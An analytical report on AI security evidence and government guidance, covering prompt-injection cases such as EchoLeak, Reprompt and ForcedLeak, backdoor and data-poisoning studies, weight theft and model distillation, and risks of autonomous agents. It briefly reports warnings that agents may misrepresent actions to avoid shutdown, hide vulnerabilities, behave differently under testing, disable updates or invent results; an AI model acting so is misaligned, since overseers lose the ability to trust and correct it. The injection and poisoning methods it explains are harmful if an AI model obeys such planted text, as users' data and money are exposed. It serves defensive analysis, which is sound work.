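*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents involving prompt injection. It dates the first real financial loss to November 2024, when someone sent messages that got an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 from its cryptocurrency wallet. But Freysa's makers had invited the public to try this, so the incident was closer to a contest than a theft.

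Researchers also dominate an older collection, which the British government commissioned. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University's *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists 22 case studies, of which 17 were the work of researchers or testers. The other five are more informative about real attackers:

- **PyTorch (2022):** somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of this machine-learning library, and it stole data from the computers of people who installed a pre-release version. This is a conventional supply chain attack.
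- **Tay (2016):** users of the website 4chan taught Microsoft's chatbot to produce abuse by sending it abusive messages, a crude form of data poisoning.
- **VirusTotal (2020):** somebody flooded this malware-sharing service with altered copies of one ransomware program, which may have been an attempt to corrupt the data that detectors learn from.
- **ID.me (2020–21):** a man claimed at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits by getting past an automated identity check.
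- **Shanghai tax office (2018–20):** two people defeated facial recognition by hijacking the camera feed, and issued false invoices in a fraud worth $77 million.

The last two cases show that criminals will attack an AI system if they can make enough money from it, but it isn't obvious that they exploited a flaw in machine learning. The man in the ID.me case put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences, then took selfies in the same wigs. The face-matching software correctly found that the selfie and the licence showed the same person. The system failed because it accepted a forged document, a mistake a careless clerk might also have made.

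The assessment's coding rule doesn't settle such cases. It assigns a weakness to AI if it exists only because of AI, to software if it would exist anyway, and to both if it arises with either. Of the 32 weaknesses listed, 11 belong to AI, 6 to software and 15, nearly half, to both. At least one of the other 17 classifications is questionable. The assessment assigns insider threats to AI alone, although companies faced them long before they used AI.

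Red teams also provide evidence about whole systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) presents eight lessons, with case studies, from Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products, in which its staff tried to imitate real attacks. The results can show what a skilled tester can break, but not which methods criminals would choose.

### Four attacks

Langflow, which IBM owns, is an open-source program for building AI workflows and agents by dragging blocks on a screen. VulnCheck's *Pwning the AI Stack* (2026) reports that attackers were known to have exploited one Langflow flaw before 2026 and 11 more during that year.

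Expel traced six of Langflow's riskiest flaws to the same mistake. The program was designed to run code or workflows for its users but didn't properly check who was asking or what they were allowed to run. In three of the six, an attacker who could reach the server did not need to log in. Field Effect (2026) describes another of the six, which CISA added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 4 August, as a direct path from network access to control of the server. The intruder might also find passwords and business data there.

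These attacks require no knowledge of language models. Requiring logins, checking ownership and installing updates promptly would have closed most of the gaps, though sometimes no update was available. According to The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* (2026), Langflow's maintainers took six months to acknowledge and fix a flaw that let attackers write files anywhere on the server. Until then, a customer's best protection was to keep the server off the public internet.

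The attack on LiteLLM also used an ordinary weakness, but the attackers' target was connected with AI. LiteLLM is a gateway through which a company's programs can use models from many vendors. One version was open to SQL injection, a flaw that parameterised queries have long been able to prevent. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited it within 36 hours and looked for databases of keys to the vendors' models. A thief can use such a key to run up a large bill at the victim's expense.

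EchoLeak is the clearest case of prompt injection. In June 2025, researchers disclosed that an outsider could extract confidential information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's emails and documents, by sending the worker an email containing hidden instructions. The worker didn't have to click on anything. When Copilot later retrieved the email to help answer a question, it could follow the instructions and pass on material from the worker's other files.

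Multifactor authentication would not have prevented this, because the attacker never logged in. Restricting Copilot's access rights would not have helped much either, since it needed to read the worker's files to be useful. The Willison and Bista rule, under which a model loses privileges while it handles a stranger's text, would have blocked the attack at its source. Code that stopped Copilot's answers from sending data outside the company could also have prevented the leak. This control is more conventional, because companies have long monitored outgoing traffic for confidential data.

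Reprompt, an attack that researchers demonstrated against Microsoft Copilot in January 2026, is a mixed case. The attacker sends the victim a link to Copilot with a prompt hidden in the web address. If the victim clicks, Copilot treats the prompt as if the victim had typed it. According to Brodt and colleagues, Copilot then repeatedly fetches new instructions from the attacker's server, so the attacker can change the task during the session.

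The first half of Reprompt exploits an old problem in web security, a link that makes a website act on a logged-in user's behalf. One of Langflow's six flaws worked similarly. The second half depends on the model following instructions in text from a website. Copilot could have interrupted the attack by requiring the victim to confirm the prompt before acting on it, or by not fetching material from unknown sites.

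| Attack | Entry point | Exploited weakness | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, 2025–26 | A server open to the internet | Missing checks on who may run code | Logins, ownership checks, updates, a firewall |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | A request to the gateway | SQL injection | A parameterised query |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | An email | Prompt injection | Fewer privileges while reading outsiders' text, or a block on outgoing data |
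| Reprompt, 2026 | A link that the victim clicks | Automatic acceptance of a prompt from a link, then prompt injection | Confirmation of the prompt, or limits on outside websites |

Criminals exploited Langflow and LiteLLM, whereas researchers demonstrated EchoLeak and Reprompt. The two demonstrations also suggest that some attacks can't be classed as either ordinary or AI-specific, because they use both kinds of weakness. Another example is ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce. Its researchers planted instructions in a web form, then got the customer data out through a domain that Salesforce still trusted after its registration had expired. Brodt and colleagues put the price of the domain at $5. Salesforce could have stopped the attack by renewing the domain or no longer trusting it, even if its agent still followed the planted instructions.

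### What the records miss

The confirmed criminal attacks are mostly ordinary, as Lai and Spring would expect, but that may partly be because security teams have had decades to learn what ordinary break-ins look like. Expel checked whether three leading vulnerability scanners could identify the most exploited flaws in ten AI tools, and the scanners covered all six of the flaws in Langflow. But no scanner can list every sentence that might mislead a model. When Copilot reads an email and then opens a file, the log may look the same whether Copilot is helping the worker or an attacker.

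In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what an investigator would need to know after an attack on an agent. Their list includes the agent's messages, the data it read, the tools it used and any changes to its memory. European law requires companies to keep logs for high-risk systems for at least six months, but it doesn't specify any of these items. An attacker who plants instructions in an agent's memory little by little could still be doing so after the earliest logs have been deleted. A compromised agent might also alter the logs.

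Reporting rules can also leave attacks unreported. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the duty depends on harm, so a company that discovers a hijacked agent before it does any damage may have nothing to report. When a flaw is published, the record may not show whether a model was involved. GitHub's advisories have no field for this, so Shifat and colleagues had to work it out by hand.

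Some errors instead overstate AI's role. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster had investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. They corrected 76 of their 253 records after checking better sources, though they usually changed only a number, a date or a model's name. Journalists may notice a failed AI agent sooner than another stolen password because AI makes a good headline.

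Given these gaps, prompt injection may be more common than the records suggest, but the gaps aren't evidence that it is. Pustozerova and colleagues, citing studies from 2023 and 2024, believe that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply chain attacks to sophisticated attacks that they would have to optimise against a particular model. A hidden instruction in plain English needs no such optimisation, so attackers who prefer easier methods could still use prompt injection.

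Demonstrations are also difficult to interpret, because researchers concentrate on newer attacks. They have little to gain from showing that a server without a password is easy to enter. A vendor that learns of a weakness from researchers may also fix it before anyone else finds it, which prevents the crimes that would have confirmed their work. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that an outsider could steal data from a widely used assistant, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

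The age of the evidence may matter more than any of these biases. Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University stopped collecting publications in February 2024, and only one of the organisations they interviewed had deployed its own AI system. At that time, a typical chatbot could give a bad answer but couldn't send money or delete files, so an attacker had less reason to manipulate it. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related flaws, of which 363 concern agents. Of the 102 flaws it counts in servers for the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, 95 date from 2025.

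Attackers appear to be adapting. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of longer malicious prompts, which are typical of attacks through documents and agents, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. By May, they made up almost 1% of the prompts Check Point observed. These are attempts, not successful attacks, and Check Point sells protection against them. But Google DeepMind's 2026 tests show that a persistent attacker can still succeed, and 1% of the prompts at a large company could be thousands of attempts a day.

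Wang and colleagues' collection is the best check on this trend because it runs to October 2026, when many companies were already using agents. It contains only ten harmful incidents involving an attacker, counting every method of attack. Unless victims are missing or concealing a great many others, prompt injection against agents was not yet a common cause of damage.

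## Advice on adversarial inputs, poisoned data and model weights

Confirmed attacks with adversarial inputs or poisoned data are still rare, so a company can't judge its defences by whether attacks stop. The agencies' advice is therefore most useful where an engineer can carry it out and someone else can check the result.

### Training a model to resist adversarial inputs

The 2023 guidelines mention adversarial training only in passing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries give slightly more detail in their guidance on AI supply chains. It describes an adversarial model that creates or alters training data "in unexpected ways", which conveys the idea but doesn't tell an engineer enough to act on it.

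For image classifiers, the usual method is a contest between two calculations. For each training picture, a program searches for the small change that makes the model most wrong. It then adjusts the model to give the right answer for the changed picture, and moves on to the next one. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

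Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the change to the picture, and $L$ measures how wrong the model $f_\theta$ is. The attacker searches for the $\delta$ that makes $L$ as large as possible (the inner maximum), and the developer adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that maximum as small as possible (the outer minimum). $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the attacker's change. A common benchmark sets it at 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can move by at most 8, which people barely notice.

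Adversarial training works only partly and has drawbacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from a public leaderboard with normally trained models. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet is a larger collection of photographs.

| Test | Models | Average accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost against an ordinary model of the same or a similar design |
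|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value moves by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change (a weaker attack) | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust model in the first row was right on 93.6% of pictures without an attack and 75.3% under attack. The best ordinary model was right on 99.5% of the same pictures without an attack. A company that chose the robust model would therefore get 64 mistakes per thousand pictures instead of 5 when nobody was attacking it, and about 250 when somebody was.

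The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners don't mention that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. They write that it can improve a model's overall performance. This may be true of some models, but Bunzel found only two adversarially trained image classifiers that outperformed their ordinarily trained counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The owner of the warehouse camera could follow this advice and be surprised by how often the camera missed thieves in plain jackets.

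The protection also depends on the attacker staying within the limit. A patterned jacket changes some pixels by far more than 8 steps, so training on faint changes across the whole image may not help against it. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tried nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When each model was scored on the attack that hurt it most, the models did worse than random guessing.

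Only an organisation that trains or retrains a model can use adversarial training. A council that buys a finished camera system can ask whether the vendor used it, but the agencies don't suggest what a good answer would be.

### Testing without a pass mark

More organisations can do testing. In the 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and its partners want developers to release a model only after "appropriate and effective" evaluation, such as benchmarking and red teaming. They also list free software for this, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Microsoft's Counterfit. In the 2024 deployment guidance, the NSA and its partners recommend adversarial testing after any modification. They also say that an organisation installing a new version should check that the results for accuracy, performance and security are "within acceptable limits".

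None of the documents sets those limits or specifies which attack to use, how strong it should be or how many attempts the tester should make. The result depends on all of these. The best CIFAR-10 model scores 93.6% if the tester changes nothing and 75.3% against changes of up to 8/255. With no limit on changes, the score would mean nothing, because the tester could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. Two vendors could both truthfully report that they had done adversarial testing, even if one had tried much harder than the other to break its model.

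Weak tests have misled researchers too. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of four attacks and found that most of the original robustness results were more than 10 percentage points too high. The developers of those models knew the field and wanted to measure robustness, so an ordinary company with a free toolkit and a deadline will probably do worse.

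The agencies had a reasonable basis for not setting a single pass mark, because a failure rate that is tolerable when sorting holiday photographs could be dangerous in a car. But they could have asked testers to record the attack, its strength, and the model's accuracy with and without it. Bunzel wants researchers to add the accuracy of an ordinary model, so that readers can see how much accuracy was lost in making the model robust. With those figures, an auditor could repeat the test and a buyer could compare two products, even if each organisation chose its own pass mark.

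### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The NCSC and its partners also suggest, as an option, detecting out-of-distribution inputs, such as the child's chest X-ray submitted to a model trained on adults. Detecting these inputs is an unsolved research problem, so a company can't simply buy a product that does it.

Most detectors check either how uncertain the model is or how far a new input's features (the internal measurements from which the model computes its answer) are from those of the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither check shows whether an input is unfamiliar. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane as a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features the model uses to distinguish dogs from cats. The same model may be uncertain about a blurry picture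 of a cat, even though it was trained on cats.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A widely used detector based on the classifier's features scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier hadn't been trained to tell dogs from cats, so the features the detector relied on were much the same for both. Bigger models, more data and several popular refinements didn't remove the underlying problem, although detectors can do reasonably well on some benchmarks.

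The hospital could have the same problem. If its model learned to distinguish pneumonia from a healthy lung, the model's features may not reflect ribcage size, and a detector that relies on those features could fail to flag the child as unusual. Ordinary input validation, such as a check of the patient's date of birth on a receptionist's computer, could catch the problem. It is more reliable here because somebody anticipated child patients, but it won't help with unfamiliar inputs that nobody anticipated.

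A company that installs a detector also has to choose an alarm threshold. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 ordinary inputs a day, someone has to review 1,000 false alarms. The agencies give no advice on how to choose the threshold, or on what the system should do with a flagged input until a person reviews it.

### What a hash can catch

The advice on poisoned data is more precise, especially in the 2025 data guidance. The NSA and its co-authors recommend that an organisation record where its data came from and log every later change in a ledger whose entries nobody can delete. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version. Before each training run, the developers should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. An engineer can build all this with existing tools, and an auditor can test it by altering a file and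 seeing whether the training run stops.

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character or pixel value changes the code. A digital signature also proves who vouched for the file.

Suppose a curator publishes a list of links to pictures of road signs on 1 March, with a caption and a hash for each picture. A developer downloads the pictures in June and recalculates the hashes.

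| Picture | What happened | Hash in June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In May, an attacker bought the expired domain and replaced a stop sign with a speed limit sign | Different | The developer discards it |
| B | In February, an attacker posted a stop sign with a yellow sticker and the caption "speed limit", and the curator included it | The same | The developer trains on it |
| C | In April, the website's owner compressed a genuine picture to save space | Different | The developer discards it, unnecessarily |

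The check can show whether a picture changed between March and June, but not whether it was correct to begin with. Picture B was already bad when the curator recorded its hash, so the check can't detect the problem. A signature would only confirm that the curator recorded the hash.

Hashes work well against what the NSA and its co-authors call split-view poisoning, which exploits expired domains. They don't help against data that was poisoned from the start. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn about this limit directly. Readers of the 2025 data guidance have to infer it from other recommendations, such as checking that a dataset is clean before signing it.

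Those other recommendations are harder to carry out. The agencies suggest that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of *known* compromised data, but a supplier could honestly sign one after little checking. They also suggest that the collector guard against last-minute edits to Wikipedia, or "frontrunning", by copying pages in random order or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them. Wikipedia could do that, but a defence contractor, one of the intended readers, can only wait for Wikipedia to do it or use a copy that somebody else has verified.

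Data crawled from the open web is the hardest case because there is no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest looking for agreement across websites. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison those too. If an organisation lacks the resources to check such data properly, the agencies recommend not using it for now. However, a company that avoids crawled data in its own training may still start from a language model that somebody else trained on it. The agencies acknowledge this risk, call filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say that they can't yet prescribe precise methods.

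### How little poison is enough

Later research casts doubt on one suggestion in the 2025 data guidance from the NSA and other agencies. The guidance recommends adding more clean data during training to "outnumber" the poisoned examples and make the model forget them, provided the poisoned examples are few. Five months later, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that a few poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model.

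In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. They trained 72 models in all, three for each combination of settings.

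The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked on every size of model, which produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on about 260 billion:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the smallest model, the same documents were 0.0035% of the data. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text but was not far harder to poison, so the percentage was not what mattered. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

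Clean data can still help. They also found that further training on clean text after the poisoning slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Some attacks do depend on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes one that clean data could presumably dilute, although it survived all 11 defences applied to the training data itself. A developer can't know in advance which kind of attack will come, so adding clean data is a poor main defence.

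An attacker still has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for public comments on websites. They simulated the comments instead of posting any. Of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then got through the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text:

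$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would need to try almost 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. That is a lot of work for a person but not for an automated commenting program. Such programs also weaken the agencies' test of agreement between websites, at least for text. If one program can leave the same claim on thousands of sites, the number of sites that carry it no longer shows how many independent people believe it.

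Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Gibberish is also a fairly harmless result. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training, and the backdoor survived the later stages in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Larger models were more vulnerable. Their main experiments poisoned 0.1% of the training data, a much larger share than Souly and colleagues used, but the trigger still occasionally worked on the largest model when they reduced this to 0.0005%.

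Research so far is mixed on whether post-training removes the effects of poisoning. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one company to another, and found that clean post-training removed more of this bias in larger models. A model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one of 709 million kept less than 15%. However, teaching a model to prefer a car maker is very different from teaching it a hidden command, and all these models are small by commercial standards. A company that buys a model today has no good basis for assuming that post-training has removed any poisoning.

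Ordinary tests won't settle whether a model has been poisoned. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend performance tests partly because unexpected results can indicate poisoning, but they also explain that a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. Hu and colleagues confirmed this when their poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability and command-line tasks.

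The 2025 data guidance from the NSA and its partners has a similar problem. It suggests using the speed of change to distinguish poisoning from natural data drift, since gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change an attack. That may work if somebody corrupts the data of a system that is already running. But if a model was poisoned before its owner installed it, there is no clean baseline to compare it with, so monitoring would show no change until somebody used the trigger.

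### Locking up the weights

An intruder can change model weights or copy them. The 2023 guidelines are most precise about changes. The NCSC and its partners recommend that developers compute hashes or signatures of the weight files as soon as training ends and share those values, so that anyone who loads the model can confirm that nobody has altered it since. As with the road signs, this doesn't detect poisoning that happened before the hash or signature was computed. It also doesn't prevent or reveal theft, because a stolen copy has the same hash as the original.

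The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that people who download models use file formats that hold only the model's weights and can't carry hidden code. They say these formats rarely have significant downsides. An engineer can follow this advice in an afternoon, and an auditor can check it by looking at the files. Weights stored in these formats could still contain a backdoor.

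The 2023 guidelines offer little against theft beyond standard practice and unspecified controls on queries. The 2024 deployment guidance, from the NSA and its co-authors, is much better. It recommends the two-person control, encryption, isolated storage and hardware protections already described. Most of these are easy to check. For example, an auditor can ask one administrator to try exporting the weights without a second person and confirm that the system blocks the attempt. It is harder to check protection against "emanation or side channel techniques", by which an attacker infers secrets from a machine's radio signals, power use or timing. The agencies recommend hardware protections "as feasible" but don't explain how to tell whether they are good enough.

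The advice on hardware security modules (HSMs) is confusing. The agencies recommend encrypting the weights and keeping the encryption keys in an HSM, but elsewhere they recommend storing the weights themselves in a vault, in a highly restricted zone "or using an HSM". Manufacturers design HSMs to protect keys and compute with them. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, while the weights of a language model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes. A small fraud detector with 10,000 parameters needs only about 40 kilobytes and might well fit.

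For a large model, then, the sensible reading is that the weights stay encrypted on ordinary disks and the HSM holds the key. A thief who copies the disks gets nothing useful without the HSM. But the model can't run while it is encrypted, so the server has to get the key, decrypt the weights and load them into its processors' memory, where they stay for as long as customers are using the model. An intruder who controls that server may be able to read the weights there without opening the vault or persuading two administrators to do anything. A company could therefore follow all the storage advice and still have its weakest point in the server that runs the model.

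The 2025 data guidance comes closer to addressing this problem. The NSA and its co-authors recommend protecting data with secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that keep data safe during calculations. They don't discuss weights.

The size of the weights also gives defenders an advantage that the agencies overlook, because weights take much longer to copy than a password does. If the server that runs the model can send out no more than one megabit per second, which is plenty for text, a thief would need about 13 days to copy 140 gigabytes of weights through it. Limits on outgoing traffic are an old idea, but they suit model weights unusually well because the answers customers need are tiny compared with the weights. The 2024 deployment guidance doesn't mention such limits.

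### How much protection is enough

The agencies list good measures for protecting model weights but don't say which attackers each one would stop. They give the same list to a start-up worried about a disgruntled employee and a laboratory worried about a foreign intelligence service, and remind both to consider their own threats.

The research organisation RAND, which had contributed to the 2023 guidelines, tried to fill this gap in a 2024 report on securing model weights. It wanted to give developers and policymakers a shared language for threats and levels of protection. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises the method in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The researchers identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and sorted attackers by capacity, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. They estimated how feasible each kind of attack would be for each kind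 of attacker, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with preliminary benchmarks.

A speaker in *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by FAR.AI, explains that a company at SL1 can defend itself only against amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a company that a nation state has made a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were then finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, but stressed that none of this was public.

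The levels make the goal of a measure clearer. Two-person control protects well against a single dishonest employee, but much less well against a state that can recruit two employees or tamper with the hardware before delivery. A company using the 2024 list can only report how many items it has completed, whereas with a target level, a board could ask whether the company was ready for a particular kind of attacker, and an auditor could disagree with the answer.

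Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since written a standard for the top level. The June edition of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a company has to plan those years ahead to be ready by 2028 or 2029. Like NIST's planned overlays for AI, it is based on Special Publication 800-53, so even a standard for protecting weights from the world's most capable states is a stricter version of a catalogue for ordinary information systems.

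### Copying a model through its answers

Protecting weights differs most from protecting other secrets when an attacker copies the model by querying it, because each answer reveals a little about the model, while ordinary use of a bank doesn't gradually reveal its encryption key. The NCSC and its partners cite a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on this kind of attack.

With a very simple model, the copy can be exact. Suppose a lender's model takes two numbers about an applicant, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns the probability $p$ that the applicant will fail to repay. The model has three secret weights, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$:

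$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

An attacker submits three invented applicants. For $(0,0)$ the model returns 0.500, so $b = 0$. For $(1,0)$ it returns 0.731, so $w_1 = 1$. For $(0,1)$ it returns 0.269, so $w_2 = -1$. These queries give the attacker the whole model. A version with 100 inputs would take 101 queries.

The lender can make this harder by returning less information. If it rounds the probabilities to one decimal place, the second answer becomes 0.7 and the attacker calculates a weight of 0.85 instead of 1. If it returns only "approve" or "refuse", each answer reveals only which side of the cutoff the applicant is on, and the attacker needs many more queries to find the cutoff. For this reason, the NSA and its co-authors recommend returning only the minimal data required for the task.

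However, they give a different reason for the recommendation. It appears under the heading on protecting weights, as a way to make the weights harder to steal, but its stated purpose is "to inhibit model inversion". In the 2025 data guidance, the NSA and its co-authors define model inversion as using a model's outputs to uncover details of its *training data*. The 2023 guidelines distinguish inversion from the theft of weights, with a separate reference for each, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list inversion as a danger to training data.

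The advice still holds despite the slip, because returning less helps against both attacks, but the slip could mislead a reader about what to test. A hospital should worry about inversion even if it gives its model away, since the patients' records are the secret, so its auditor would try to recover a patient's details. A company that trained a model on public text may have little to fear from inversion and a lot to lose if someone copies the model, so its auditor would try to build a rival model from the answers and see how good it was.

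Large language models have far too many weights for an attacker to calculate them from a few answers. But an attacker can collect many questions and answers and train a copy on them, which is called distillation. The copy has different weights and is probably worse, but it can still do much of the same work for far less than the original cost. Encryption, two-person control and a vault do not prevent this attack.

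Limiting what a model returns is also a weaker defence for chatbots. A lender can hide its model's probabilities and still tell applicants whether they have a loan. A chatbot vendor can hide probabilities too, but it has to return the text that customers pay for, which is also what an attacker needs.

The remaining option is monitoring, and the NSA and its co-authors recommend watching for frequent or repetitive inputs and for attempts to collect the model's responses in bulk. They don't suggest a query threshold, and a vendor would struggle to choose one. A large customer that summarises a million documents a month may send more queries than a thief, who can also spread queries across a hundred accounts and ask a different question each time.

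## What the guidance says about autonomous agents

The first two joint documents contain little advice on agents. The 2023 guidelines have one bullet on the subject, which recommends restricting the actions that AI components can trigger. The 2024 deployment guidance adds little about agents specifically, since its advice on least privilege covers every user and program.

The 2023 bullet point was sound, but companies still had to work out which actions to restrict, how an agent should prove its identity and who should approve a payment.

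The 2026 agent guidance, published in May, gives more detailed advice. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cyber security guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The guidance has 108 bullets on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, plus 18 ordinary prerequisites in its appendix.

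ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that an agent can pursue a goal that nobody has fully specified, and that some systems create further agents to handle parts of the job. An agent chooses its own steps, so its developer can't list everything it will do before it runs, as they could for a payroll program, and has to decide in advance which steps to forbid.

The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to consider alternatives, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. They say that until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

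### Five groups of risk

*Privilege* risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, or when somebody else uses its identity. The agencies mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Agents identify themselves with secret keys or tokens, which are easier to steal and misuse if an organisation never changes them or shares one among several agents. Administrators have had all these problems with other software.

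*Design and configuration* risks are also mostly familiar. In one hypothetical case, a customer support agent checks its permissions when it starts and then keeps relying on the result. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the agent's account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Conventional programs with stale permissions and poor network segmentation can fail in the same way.

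*Behaviour* risks are the most specific to AI. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. This can happen without an attack, and the agent may need permission to manage updates. The agencies also warn that agents can misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, conceal vulnerabilities they discover, and behave differently during testing.

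*Structural* risks come from connecting agents to one another and to tools. The agencies describe a group of agents that keep handing unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true, and one agent picks a malicious tool that sends harmful instructions back into the group. Engineers have long dealt with failures that spread through a network, but a conventional program missing some data doesn't usually make up a plausible substitute.

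*Accountability* risks appear after something has gone wrong. If several agents were involved in a mistaken payment, an investigator may be unable to tell which one caused the mistake. Running the same prompt again may produce a different action. The logs can be so long and repetitive that the useful entries are hard to find.

Prompt injection can contribute to several of these groups. The agencies name it five times but don't rank it against other attacks. They are often quoted as calling it the "most pervasive" threat to agents, but that line isn't in the document. They do call strict adherence to least privilege critical.

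### The procurement agent, step by step

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with an agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. The right-hand column below gives this report's own classification of each failure.

| What happens | What went wrong | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts | Excessive privileges | Ordinary |
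| It evaluates the agent's permissions only at deployment | No later review of access | Ordinary |
| Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs and actions | No independent check | Ordinary, but worse with language models |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow | Insecure component | Ordinary |
| The attacker sends carefully crafted requests and gains the use of the agent's privileges | The agent acts for somebody who lacks the right to ask | Possibly the model |
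| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert | No second approval and weak monitoring | Ordinary |
| The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection | No record of whose request the agent was carrying out | Mostly ordinary |

The problem in the third row is worse with language models because an agent may treat another agent's output as an instruction. A conventional program that accepts a false invoice total will pay the wrong amount, but it won't start a new task because of a sentence in the invoice.

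The fifth row is the hardest to classify, because the agencies don't specify how the attacker gets from the tool to the agent's privileges. The tool may hold a copy of the agent's access token, in which case the attacker can use the token to call the payment system directly, without involving the language model.

If the tool has no token, the attacker has to act through the agent. For example, the attacker could make a tool that looks up delivery dates return a date followed by a sentence telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and to pay the outstanding invoice into the new account. A conventional program expecting a date would reject the sentence or store it as meaningless text. The agent might follow it, because language models don't reliably separate data from instructions.

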